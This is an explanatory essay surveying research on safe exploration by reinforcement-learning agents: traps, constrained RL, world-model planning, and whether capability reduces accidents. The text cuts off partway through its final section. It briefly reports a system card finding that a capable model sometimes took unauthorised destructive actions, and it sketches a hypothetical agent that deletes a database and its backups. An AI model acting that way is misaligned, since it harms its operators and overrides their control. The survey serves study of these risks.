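# Whether safe exploration becomes easier or harder as AI agents become more capable

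## What safe exploration is and how capability could change it

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an environment without causing serious or irreversible harm. It arises for any agent that must act before it knows what its actions will do. AI researchers have mostly studied it in robots and simulated worlds, where agents learn by trial and error and a mistake can wreck a robot. It applies equally to AI systems that operate computers, networks or industrial plants.

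Researchers disagree about whether safe exploration becomes easier or harder as agents become more capable, meaning better at predicting, planning and completing tasks across many settings. Some argue that exploratory accidents are failures of prediction and will become rarer as prediction improves. Others argue that capable agents attempt new, high-impact actions whose consequences their training hasn't covered. Both could be true of the same agent, so it helps to break the problem into parts before weighing either view.

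### Exploring and exploiting

*Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* calls the usual everyday example the "restaurant problem". A person who has just moved to a new city tries a few restaurants and finds a favourite. Going back there exploits what they already know, and trying somewhere else explores. Someone who explores too much gives up a lot of reliably good dinners, while someone who never explores may miss a better restaurant. Safety is barely a concern here, because a bad choice can usually do no worse than spoil an evening.

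*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. The robot should experiment with different ways of mopping to find a good one, but it should not experiment with putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

Engineers train many such agents by reinforcement learning. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up, in which the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that signals how good the action was. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect. An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, such as a single game or delivery. Rewards are one kind of training signal; labels and demonstrations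 are others.

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated reward would never find out that its estimates were wrong. The simplest solution is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one it rates best. If ε is 0.05, about one step in twenty is random. *When should agents explore* treats this as a switch between two modes, and notes that even when the overall share of exploratory steps is fixed, the agent can explore early in training or late, in single steps or in long stretches, and various events could trigger the switch. In directed exploration, a more refined method, the agent also considers how uncertain each estimate is and favours options it has seldom tried. Some algorithms go further and have the agent assume that whatever it does not know will turn out well. *Safe Exploration via Policy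 Priors* describes this optimism as efficient when safety during learning is not a concern. An optimistic agent that is wrong gets a bad result, learns from it and does not go back. When safety does matter, the agent may only try behaviour that it has strong grounds to think safe.

Trained agents explore in two ways, and greater capability affects each differently. Across-episode exploration is variation that the training algorithm adds so that later versions of the policy improve. An example is the random actions in epsilon-greedy, which an engineer can reduce or turn off. Within-episode exploration is information-gathering that the trained policy itself chooses because it helps with the present task, as when a cleaning robot opens a cupboard to see whether the mop is inside, or a software agent reads a configuration file before editing it. The amount of within-episode exploration results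 from training, and engineers don't set it directly. The distinction is less clear for an agent that keeps learning while in use and has no clear episodes.

### Traps and the way back

Exploration is dangerous, rather than merely wasteful, when it can lead to a trap, a state from which the agent or the world cannot recover. An environment without traps is ergodic, meaning the agent can reach every state again from every other. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) described this informally as an environment where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They observed that almost all exploration methods of the time assumed ergodicity, and that their inventors presented the assumption as a harmless technicality. The assumption allows an algorithm to head for the states it has visited least, since it can always come back. Most physical systems would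 break long before such an algorithm had learned anything useful.

People explore safely without much thought. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, a novice pilot of a radio-controlled helicopter lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down again, and for a long time stays low enough to land safely if the motor is cut. A driver who wants to get better on snow first goes to a wide open space. A skier stays out of valleys that have no lift. These people all know they can get back from where they are, though they don't know in detail what lies beyond the limit.

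Moldovan and Abbeel turned this habit into a definition. A policy is safe to a chosen level δ if, whenever someone halts the exploration, a return policy exists that would bring the agent home with probability at least δ. For the helicopter, this means a probability of at least δ of landing safely whenever its operator recalls it. The definition applies to whole policies because the same step can be safe or ruinous, depending on what the agent does next and how often. The agent must also know enough to find its way back. In one of their examples, an agent considers two maps equally likely, and each shows a different route home. Setting out is unsafe, even though the agent is certain it could get home if it knew which map was right. Checking whether any δ-safe policy exists is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so their algorithm imposes a stricter condition that a computer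 can check, which also rules out some safe exploration.

Moldovan and Abbeel also call it critical for safety that an agent can learn about situations before visiting them. An agent can do this with a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of its actions. Similarly, a skier who can read a map can learn that a valley has no lift without skiing into it. If more capable agents have better world models, they should be better at this, though there are theorems about how much any learner can find out about traps without falling into one.

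### What "Concrete Problems" offers each view

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which contains material for both sides of the dispute, lists safe exploration among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may give the system the wrong objective, or may have the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. Safe exploration belongs to a third category, in which the objective is right and the system would behave correctly if it had "perfect beliefs", but it acts on too little data, badly chosen data, or a model too crude for the task. This classification suggests that better beliefs would solve the problem. But every real agent has imperfect beliefs, and the classification doesn't settle how fast harm falls as those beliefs improve.

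"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes exploratory actions as ones that do not look ideal on current information but help the agent learn. In an Atari game, a bad exploratory action can at worst lose the agent some points or a life. A robot helicopter can hit the ground or damage property, and an industrial control system can do worse. Epsilon-greedy and R-max, an algorithm that assumes untried actions are highly rewarding, do nothing to avoid such outcomes. Yet a little knowledge is often enough to avoid them. A person who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and it takes almost no prior knowledge of tigers to see which is safer. Buying the book is also a way of exploring, so knowledge can both rule out a dangerous experiment and point to a safer source of the same information.

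In the same pages, Amodei and colleagues give reasons to expect trouble from more sophisticated agents. They warn that exploration strategies that follow a consistent plan over a long time, instead of making scattered random moves, "could actually have even greater potential for harm". A consistent plan built on a mistaken belief can take a robot a long way in the wrong direction, whereas random steps tend to leave it near where it started.

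"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also raises a concern about safeguards that engineers write by hand. A helicopter's programmers can add an override that spins the propellers to gain altitude whenever the machine gets too close to the ground. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. An agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation can fail in too many ways to list, and the problem gets harder as agents become more autonomous and their surroundings more complex. The paper also says that greater autonomy generally increases the risk of accidents. A system that only makes recommendations to people has limited power to do harm, whereas one that controls an industrial process can cause harm that people may not be able to correct.

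Amodei and colleagues group the remedies into six families: performance criteria that count rare disasters heavily, expert demonstrations that reduce the need to explore, exploration in simulation, exploration within bounds where any mistake is recoverable or limited, oversight by a trusted policy that can rescue the agent, and human checks on risky actions. Several of these should work better with a better world model, because a simulator is a world model and a trusted policy needs one to judge what it can recover from. Human checks, however, should get harder as agents become more capable. An agent may explore too often or too fast for people to keep up, so it has to judge for itself which actions are risky enough to refer to a mentor, a trusted human or system that can make the decision instead.

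These arguments all rest on examples and earlier literature, not on experiments testing how capability changes the risk. Amodei and colleagues also do not call safe exploration a capabilities problem, meaning one that ordinary progress in AI would solve by itself. Others made that stronger claim later.

### Three meanings of "easier"

Part of the disagreement comes from the different meanings of "easier". It can mean that an agent makes fewer mistakes per exploratory action, or that exploration does less total harm, counting the consequences of every action. It can also mean that designers need less effort to keep the agent safe because they have fewer failures to anticipate, less supervision to provide and simpler simulators to build.

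How often an agent makes mistakes can be a poor guide to how hard it is to make its exploration safe. An agent that acts at random inside a sealed simulation makes mistakes constantly, but they harm nothing, so its designers have little safety work to do. An agent that runs a power grid might hardly ever err and still need years of safety engineering, because its designers cannot list in advance what to guard against.

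In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had a uniquely low rate of reckless or destructive actions when working as an agent, but that when such actions did occur, they tended to have more dramatic consequences than those of less capable earlier models. This finding, from the model's system card (a report on its testing and behaviour), is the company's judgement of its own product. It also covers more than exploration, because it includes actions that an agent's operators had not authorised, whether or not the agent was trying to learn anything.

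The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's analogy for the apparent paradox. A careful, seasoned mountaineering guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice does, presumably because the novice's clients are on an easier mountain. Anthropic similarly attributes the added risk from its model to greater capabilities and the new uses they make possible, with no decline in how well the model behaves.

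### A sum for expected harm

A simple product keeps these factors separate. It is a bookkeeping device adopted here, not a formula from the literature:

**expected harm = number of exploratory actions × chance that one goes badly wrong × severity when it does**

Severity here means the average damage of an exploratory action that has gone badly wrong. It depends heavily on the agent's reach, the range of actions it can carry out and how much of the world they can change. Suppose that a more capable agent replaces an older one. The chance of a bad mistake falls tenfold, the agent takes five times as many exploratory actions, and each serious mistake does twenty times the damage. With invented figures:

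| | Older agent | More capable agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory actions | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 times as many |
| Chance that one goes badly wrong | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | a tenth |
| Expected accidents | 10 | 5 | half |
| Severity of each, in arbitrary units | 1 | 20 | 20 times |
| Expected harm | 10 | 100 | 10 times |

The more capable agent causes half as many accidents but ten times the harm. It takes 5 times as many actions and its accidents are 20 times as severe, so its chance of a serious mistake per action would have to fall a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000, to keep total harm the same. With any smaller drop, total harm rises even though the error rate has fallen.

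Greater capability could raise or lower each factor. The number of exploratory actions might well fall, since an agent that can learn about a danger by reading has less need to encounter it. The factors also affect one another. Operators who see few accidents may give an agent more tasks and wider permissions, so a lower error rate could increase both the number of actions and the severity of the harm. The sum also leaves out the benefits of exploration. An agent that never explores gets the best possible score, zero, but learns nothing, so a fair comparison between two agents has to hold roughly constant what they learn or get done.

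A more serious limitation is that an average can hide rare, extreme losses. Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point for each time step the trip takes. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1% chance on every trip that someone destroys the robot for good. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route looks better per trip, averaging about 89 points against 80. But a robot that always takes it has only about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred trips, and less than 1% of surviving five hundred. Destruction is a trap, and the loss includes every delivery the robot would otherwise have made.

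Standard training can give an agent the same blind spot, because it maximises expected reward. In another of Baumann and colleagues' examples, a player repeatedly stakes everything on a coin toss, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. Yet after two rounds, only one of the four equally likely outcomes leaves a player ahead. In the long run, a few enormous winnings keep the average up while almost everyone ends up with close to nothing. When researchers trained a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on this game, its policies also lost money, though more slowly than staking everything would.

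With harm, by contrast, a few enormous losses can make up nearly all of the average. The older agent in the table has an expected harm of 10 units from a thousand actions. An agent whose exploratory actions each carry a one-in-a-million chance of a 10,000-unit loss has the same expected harm over a thousand actions. In a thousand-action trial, the older agent's designers will see about ten small accidents and can start fixing the causes. The other agent has a 99.9% chance of finishing the same trial without an accident.

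## The argument that capable agents stop making exploratory mistakes

People who expect safe exploration to become easier usually have one factor of that sum in mind, the chance that an exploratory action goes badly wrong. Their argument has four steps:

1. An exploratory accident is an outcome the agent would not have chosen had it foreseen it.
2. Foresight is a capability.
3. Developers will improve this capability anyway, because an agent that cannot foresee the results of its actions is of little use to anyone.
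4. So exploratory accidents will become rarer without any special effort to prevent them.

*Alignment is not all you need*, an essay by a staff member at the AI safety training organisation BlueDot Impact, presents the conclusion as a familiar opinion in the field. On this view, malfunctions "will largely resolve themselves as we get more competent AI systems". Developers should be cautious about deploying systems that still make mistakes, but a global catastrophe is unlikely "outside specific contexts". The essay is mainly about other problems and offers no evidence on malfunctions.

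*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more careful version of the argument. The paper, from Google DeepMind, plans for systems at least as able as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It distinguishes misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, from mistakes, in which a short sequence of the system's outputs directly causes harm that the system did not know would result. In the paper's example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line until the line burns out, because the agent does not know that it needs maintenance.

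Shah and colleagues expect severe harm to be much less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, and they leave mistakes out of their paper's scope. They reason that because a mistake involves no adversary, ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should work about as well on AI mistakes as it has on human ones.

This claim is weaker than the four-step argument. By severe harm Shah and colleagues mean large-scale harm to humanity, so a burnt-out line and a power cut would not count, and their judgement leaves open how common such accidents will be. Better capabilities are also only one of the four remedies they list for mistakes. The other three take deliberate effort: keeping AI systems out of situations with extreme stakes, using shields that verify the safety of an action, and deploying systems in stages. Their definition of a mistake also covers only short sequences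 of outputs. A month-long plan built on a false belief fits it poorly, although Amodei and colleagues singled out long, consistent plans as a possible source of greater harm.

The power-grid example also shows that foresight depends on information as well as skill. However well an agent understands electricity, it can't deduce the condition of a particular line from physics alone. A capable agent would probably notice that it lacked this information and look for a maintenance record. If there were no record, it could send an engineer to inspect the line, or raise the load and watch what happened. Both are exploration, but raising the load could cause the accident the agent was trying to avoid.

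### Meaning well and knowing enough

The four-step argument only works for an agent that is trying to do what its operators want, because knowledge makes an agent more competent without changing its motives. Suppose an assistant sends lilies to a client who owns a cat, not knowing that lilies are poisonous to cats. He means well, so once somebody tells him, he will send roses. But if he wanted to harm the cat, the same fact would make him more dangerous.

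Many AI safety researchers separate the task of building an agent that tries to do what its operators want from the task of making it capable enough to succeed. The division is useful in practice because a well-meaning agent can ask questions, accept correction and help find its own errors, which is also why some researchers treat mistakes as less urgent. This is a reason to work on motives first, but it doesn't show that a well-meaning agent's errors will be small.

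An agent's skill at planning can make its mistakes more harmful. For example, two agents might both wrongly believe that a company's old customer database is a spare copy. The weaker one tries to delete it, gets an error message and stops. The stronger one works out which permissions it needs, moves the services that depend on the database, deletes it, and removes the backups to save space. It carries out every step correctly, and the company loses its customer data.

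A defender of the argument can reply that a well-meaning agent would check with its operator before doing anything irreversible. If the agent can predict that the operator would say no, going ahead shows that its motives were wrong. This reply covers many cases, including most versions of the database story. It fails when the agent wrongly predicts that the operator would say yes, or when it asks and gets a yes because its false beliefs made its description of the plan misleading. A capable agent should make such errors less often, but the check depends on some of the same beliefs as the plan, so it can't be a fully independent safeguard.

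The agent also has to recognise which actions to check, and this depends partly on values. No action is strictly reversible, because nobody can restore the world to exactly its earlier state. When people call an action reversible, they mean that they can undo the part that matters to them. Deleting a folder of old drafts is trivial for one writer and a serious loss for another. An agent that is very unsure what its operators care about will also be unsure which of its actions are drastic.

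One way around this is to start the agent on a small set of actions and widen the set slowly, with people deliberating at length over any action that looks high-impact. Another is to penalise the agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of goals, even goals picked at random, which measures impact without having to settle anyone's values. Burning down a warehouse would be penalised under almost any set of goals, because the ashes are useful for so few of them. Either remedy could make a well-meaning agent much safer, but somebody has to build it and accept the loss of speed. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that accidents will decline without special effort.

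### Who decides what counts as an accident

The argument defines an accident as an outcome the agent would not have chosen, but engineers use the word for any harm they did not intend. A robot rewarded only for clean floors might drag a cabinet across the parquet to find out whether there is dirt behind it, knowing that the cabinet will scratch the wood. Its engineers would consider this an accident during exploration even though the robot chose it, and better foresight would not prevent it.

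If a mistake is an action that sets back the agent's own goals, more capable agents make fewer mistakes almost by definition, because a capable agent is one that reliably achieves its goals. This standard assumes that the agent has stable goals, which is doubtful for many trained systems. The training signal could be the standard instead, so that an accident is anything that earns a low reward. But a trained agent can earn a low reward by mishandling a situation unlike those it trained on. Safe exploration would then be no different from the general problem of making what an agent has learned carry over to new situations.

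Most research on safe exploration takes the engineer's point of view. It typically aims to train something like a self-driving car without a single collision, using what the engineers already know. They might have a person watch the training and block dangerous moves, or write a rule that the agent cannot break. These methods can make an agent safe before it has any foresight of its own. They show that accidents can fall for reasons other than the agent's capability, and that a more capable agent need not have fewer of what the engineers count as accidents.

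Asking for low regret avoids the word "accident" altogether. An agent's regret is the total reward that the best policy would have earned minus the total that the agent earned while learning. Suppose a warehouse robot can spend 100 trials learning a faster way to stack boxes. Each trial loses 1 point, and the new method then earns 2 extra points on each of the next 1,000 jobs, for a net gain of 1,900. Now add a 1-in-1,000 chance on each trial that the shelves collapse, losing 100,000 points. The expected loss from collapses over the 100 trials is 10,000 points, which exceeds the gain, so a low-regret robot keeps its old method. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 1,000 points, and the robot should run the trials for an expected net gain of 900.

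So when catastrophes are possible and the reward counts them in full, learning well includes learning safely. This is probably the best argument for treating safe exploration as part of ordinary progress in AI. It also covers harms that vary in degree, such as a way of moving that slowly wears out a robot's arm. But it applies only if the reward includes the harm, and in the earlier example damage to the parquet did not lower the robot's reward. The robot must also know roughly how likely a collapse is. It could not learn this from the trials themselves, because at either rate a hundred trials would probably pass without a collapse.

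### Mistakes that the policy does not make

Commercial pressure to improve agents applies most clearly to within-episode exploration. An agent that gathers information well finishes more tasks, so ordinary training rewards this skill. Across-episode exploration is the variation that the algorithm itself adds. Training does not reward it in the same way, and it often worsens performance in the current episode.

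For example, a company that wants its cars to cope better with collisions needs collision data, which a training algorithm could gather by steering real cars into walls. The current policy might drive very well and predict the crash accurately, but the algorithm overrides it. Making this kind of exploration less harmful is a separate research problem that would remain even if the trained policy never made a mistake by its own standards.

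Capability does reduce exploratory mistakes indirectly. A learner that needs a million collisions to learn about walls is far more dangerous than one that needs ten, so faster learning is usually safer. Prior knowledge helps too. Silver and Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, observe in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that language models rely less on exploration because of what they absorb from human data. They regard this as a limitation, because they think human data puts a ceiling on what agents can achieve. They argue that agents should learn mainly from their own experience, and they look forward to methods of real-world exploration that find behaviour "radically different from human priors". If developers follow this advice, more capable agents will explore more, in places where human knowledge is less of a guide.

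### Learning from the consequences

Silver and Sutton nevertheless think that learning from experience may have safety benefits, for reasons that add to the four-step argument. They describe agents that use world models and keep correcting their predictions. A health assistant might predict how a recommendation will affect a user's sleep or heart rate, compare the prediction with what happens, and update. An agent that keeps learning can adjust when hardware breaks or society changes, while a fixed system might carry on as before. It could also notice that its behaviour is causing people concern or distress, and act differently.

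Silver and Sutton suggest that the same applies to the agent's goals. Developers could let the reward function adapt to feedback from users, so that people could often correct a bad one step by step. In the thought experiment about an AI that maximises paperclips, for example, signs of human concern would change the reward before paperclip production used up the Earth's resources. They add that this would not guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

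*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton's paper, objects that they treat the problem of making such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare as straightforward. That objection concerns motives, but exploration adds another difficulty because correction by trial and error requires people and agents to survive the errors. Silver and Sutton's example of success is AlphaProof, which started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs created by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking program. AlphaProof could fail any number of times because a failed proof harms nobody, whereas a health assistant learns that its advice was bad from someone who has already followed it.

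They also point out that physical experience takes time. Trials for a new drug can't be finished overnight, for example, and such delays may limit how fast AI can improve itself. This limit is real for drug trials but much weaker for software agents, which can act and see the result within seconds.

### Foresight before reach

The four-step argument requires that, for each dangerous action, the agent can recognise the danger by the time it is first able and permitted to take that action. Better foresight in the long run is not enough. An agent that learns to predict power cuts in its second year of running a grid has already run it for a year without that ability. Well-meaning dictators are a rough parallel, since power often enlarges the effects of their misunderstandings. A more capable agent should be better than they were at thinking through consequences, but that improvement has to keep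 up with its growing power.

Gradual progress would make this easier to arrange, because developers could test each system before giving its successor more to do. Shah and colleagues assume roughly gradual progress and give evidence for it. Forecasts of average scores on broad sets of tests have come within 20 percentage points of the actual results when developers used ten times as much computing power for training. Scores on single tasks are often harder to predict, however, and recognising a particular danger is more like a single task than an average. Shah and colleagues also warn that outsiders may discover how to get more out of a model already in use, which would suddenly give its users capabilities that nobody had tested for safety.

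Developers could wait for evidence that an agent has foresight before they let it do more, but competition discourages waiting. *Alignment is not all you need* describes intense pressure to deploy advanced AI early, because a company that slows down for safety may lose its lead to a less careful one. Competition also speeds up work on foresight, but training a better model can take months, while a company can give an existing one new permissions in an afternoon.

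## Testing an action in prediction instead of in the world

Some agents learn a world model and test their plans in it before acting. Researchers call this model-based safe reinforcement learning. Experiments with such agents are the most direct evidence on whether better prediction makes accidents during exploration less likely.

Most of these methods follow roughly the same loop:

1. Collect records of someone acting in the environment, ideally someone careful.
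2. Train a world model on those records, so that it predicts the next state from the current state and an action.
3. Starting from the present state, imagine many possible sequences of actions and predict where each would lead.
4. Estimate the total reward of each sequence and its total cost, a separate number that measures harm.
5. Discard the sequences whose predicted cost is above a set limit, and choose the one with the highest predicted reward from the rest.
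6. Carry out the first action or the first few, add the results to the records, update the model and plan again.

A warehouse robot might use a learned model to simulate 500 routes round a corner and find that 300 of them hit a shelf. It picks the fastest of the other 200, moves a short way and repeats the process. The 300 collisions happen only in the model, so they cause no damage. But someone still has to collect the model's first training data without causing accidents and decide which outcomes count as harmful.

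### Counting accidents during training

The idea of a separate cost comes from constrained reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains it with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designers fix the fine before training. If trips pay well enough, the car may learn to drive recklessly despite the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designers instead choose an acceptable collision rate and adjust the fine during training until the car meets it.

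Safety Gym is a set of simulated worlds for testing such methods. A robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving obstacles. Three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter make 18 environments with constraints. The layout changes at random in every episode so that an agent can't memorise a safe path.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, measures safety over the whole of training, because an agent that ends up safe may have had thousands of accidents along the way. Earlier researchers had counted how often an agent entered a forbidden state. Ray and colleagues approved of this but chose a cost rate, the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps, so that they could compare runs of different lengths. They concede that a very long run could "average away"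 accidents that happened early. The plain count is probably the better guide where accidents are irreversible.

They compared five algorithms across the 18 environments. The figures below are relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that had no information about costs:

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit at the end | Cost rate over all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO (no constraint) | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
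| CPO (constrained) | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian (constrained) | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian (constrained) | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

The two Lagrangian algorithms adjust the fine automatically, as in the car example. By the end of training, they had cut the excess cost to about 2% or 3% of PPO's. Over all of training, though, their cost rate was about a quarter of PPO's, and they earned only a quarter to a third of its reward. TRPO earned slightly more reward than PPO, but doing better at the task did not make it safer. None of the five algorithms uses a world model, and each has to learn about hazards largely by running into them.

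### Asking people about imagined behaviour

A world model also lets people judge behaviour that has never happened. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for doing this called ReQueST. A program first trains a world model on recorded behaviour. It then invents sequences of behaviour, asks a user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and uses the labels to train a reward model, which predicts what the user would say about new cases. The program asks about behaviour when the reward model is unsure of the answer, when that model predicts a very high or very low reward, or when the behaviour is unlike anything the user has already labelled.

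In one test, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal in the lower left while avoiding a trap in the upper right. The agent started near the goal during training, but Reddy and colleagues moved its starting point to the corner near the trap for the test. Agents whose reward models were trained only on real movements had rarely been near the trap, and they failed 75% of the time. ReQueST trained its reward model on labels for imagined positions all over the square. That model correctly classified every unsafe position, and the agent using it never entered the trap.

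Reddy and colleagues deliberately made the training and test situations very different, which favours a method that lets the user be asked about places the agent has not visited. The user was a program that always gave the right answer. The world model was also trained on random movements, which in a real environment could cause the accidents the method is supposed to prevent. Reddy and colleagues reply that one world model can serve many later tasks, so the random movements need not be repeated for each task, and that safe demonstrations by experts could replace them.

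Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with real people and safer data. Their agent had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate, in a simulated 3D arena. One version of the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, told to look around widely but stay safe, and produced about 15,000 recordings for the world model. Contractors spent another ten hours watching clips generated by the world model and drawing a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The finished agent planned by predicting the results of 128 random sequences of 100 steps and choosing the best one. It carried out the first 50 actions of that sequence, then planned again.

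A standard agent without a world model fell off the edge more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes contractors made while recording. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the recordings that contained falls and retrained everything, the agent was about as safe as before, so it did not need to see a fall to avoid one. But the ReQueST agent was worse at the task, eating two apples on average while the standard agent ate all three.

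Much of the foresight in this experiment came from the contractors, who already knew that falling was bad and gave positions near the edge low scores on their curves. Rahtz and colleagues point out that this depends on people being able to recognise the danger and, to some extent, see it approaching. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. For tasks such as helicopter aerobatics, only a few experts could record safe behaviour.

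### Planning within a limit on harm

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses a world model both to predict cost, a measure of safety violations, and to choose actions. It adds cost predictions to DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a compressed model of its environment from camera images. One version of SafeDreamer imagines at least 500 sequences of actions, each 15 steps long. If enough of them fall below the cost limit, it selects the safe ones with the highest predicted reward. If too few do, it selects those with the lowest predicted cost. It then generates new sequences similar to the ones it selected, repeats this for six rounds, and carries out a single action before planning again. A faster version trains a policy inside the world model, so the agent does not have to plan at every step.

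On five tasks from an updated version of Safety Gym, the faster version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, and incurred 94.3% less cost. In a car-racing game where each step with a skidding wheel adds 1 to the cost, DreamerV3 averaged a reward of 775 and a cost of 580, while SafeDreamer averaged 763 and 0.04. DreamerV3 could predict the track well enough to race on it, but its objective didn't penalize skidding. Better prediction reduced the harm only once Huang and colleagues had specified what the agent should avoid. On a harder racing circuit, safety required giving up a larger share of reward, which fell from 32.2 to 25.3 as cost fell from 56.4 to 0.4.

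These results describe agents near the end of training. SafeDreamer starts with data from a random policy, so its first data isn't collected safely. On the harder circuit, it needed about 1.5 million steps to bring safety violations near zero, and a real racing car could do a lot of damage in that time.

### Guarantees that hold from the first episode

Researchers at ETH Zurich published two methods in 2026 that aim to keep the agent safe throughout training. Both come with proofs that, with high probability, the expected penalty in every episode stays within a chosen limit. This doesn't rule out violations. If a collision carries a penalty of 1 and the limit is 0.1, an agent that collides in one episode out of ten is within the limit. The limit also has to be above zero, because both analyses assume that some policy stays strictly below it, and penalties can't be negative.

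*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* describes the first method, SOOPER, which gives the agent a cautious fallback policy that is already safe. Before each action, the agent estimates the safety cost still to come if it takes the action and then hands over to the fallback. This estimate is pessimistic because it includes a penalty wherever the world model is uncertain. If the estimate plus the cost so far is below the allowed limit, the agent takes the action; otherwise the fallback takes over. This resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that an exploring agent always have a way to return.

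Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already used 4. The model predicts that the agent will use 3 more, and the situation is unfamiliar, so the penalty is 4. The total is 11, so the fallback takes over. After more experience of similar situations, the penalty falls to 2. The total is then 9, so the agent may try the action.

In this example, the budget for permitted harm stayed at 10, and the better model allowed the agent to explore something that had been off limits. The designers could have lowered the budget instead, and the same improvement would then have made exploration safer. The designers decide whether a more accurate model leads to more exploration or more safety.

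In the second method, from *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the agent draws several world models that are all plausible given its starting knowledge, and accepts only policies that stay within the budget in every one. If at least one of the models is very close to the truth, an accepted policy should be safe in reality too. The proof therefore depends on drawing enough models to include one that close.

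That number can be very large. Suppose a system's state is a single quantity, such as a temperature, and one random model in 20 is close enough to the truth. The agent then needs 90 models to be 99% sure of including a close one, according to Vignola and colleagues' formula. If the state consists of four such quantities, a model has to be close on all four. Only one random model in 160,000 is, so the agent needs about 740,000 models. They call this bound conservative and report that far fewer models are enough in practice. They also tested a version with neural networks that handles larger problems, but the proof covers only Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model that gives a margin of uncertainty with each prediction.

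Both proofs also require a lot of knowledge before the agent's first step. SOOPER needs the safe fallback policy, a world model whose margins of uncertainty contain the truth, and known limits on how sharply the environment, the rewards and the costs can change. Safety Gym's default costs, strictly speaking, break this last condition, because they jump from 0 to 1 when a robot touches a vase. Vignola and colleagues need a starting model with a known limit on its error, and at least one policy that would be safe in every world the limit allows. They say that without prior knowledge, safety during exploration is "generally ill-posed", because nobody could certify any policy as safe.

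*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* reports that SOOPER was substantially safer and performed better than competing methods, both in simulation and on real robots. Vignola and colleagues also report safe learning on a real robot. These results are encouraging for machines that engineers understand well, but they are weaker evidence about agents in settings where nobody can write down the possible worlds or supply a policy that is safe in all of them.

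### Does more data or a bigger model make exploration safer?

Alex Ray, one of the creators of Safety Gym, commented under the name Aray on a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. He thought that "for the moment", helping an agent learn more from each trial probably also improved safe exploration. He added that developers might at some point have to make an agent learn other things more slowly so that it learns about safety faster.

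Such a trade-off could arise because serious accidents are rare, so a model can get a high average score by predicting ordinary events very well while learning almost nothing about accidents. Huang and colleagues gave unsafe events more weight when training their cost model, which seemed to help reduce costs. They suggest this was because unsafe events were much rarer in the data than safe ones.

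Experiments that vary data or model size only partly support the link between better world models and safety. Rahtz and colleagues trained their world model on 19 amounts of data and found that its prediction error decreased smoothly as the data grew, but they did not measure whether the agent also fell less often. Huang and colleagues varied the size of the compressed state in which SafeDreamer represents its surroundings, and found on one crowded task that a larger state reduced safety violations more. When they stopped training the model to reconstruct its camera images, violations did not decrease.

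So a more detailed picture of its surroundings can make an agent safer, at least in these small simulated worlds. But neither experiment measures how total accidents over training change as models get larger, and the argument that capability will solve the problem depends most on that.

### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

An average error rate can make a world model look safer than it is, because a planner selects plans for their high predicted reward rather than at random. Some plans have a high predicted reward only because the model fails to predict a danger.

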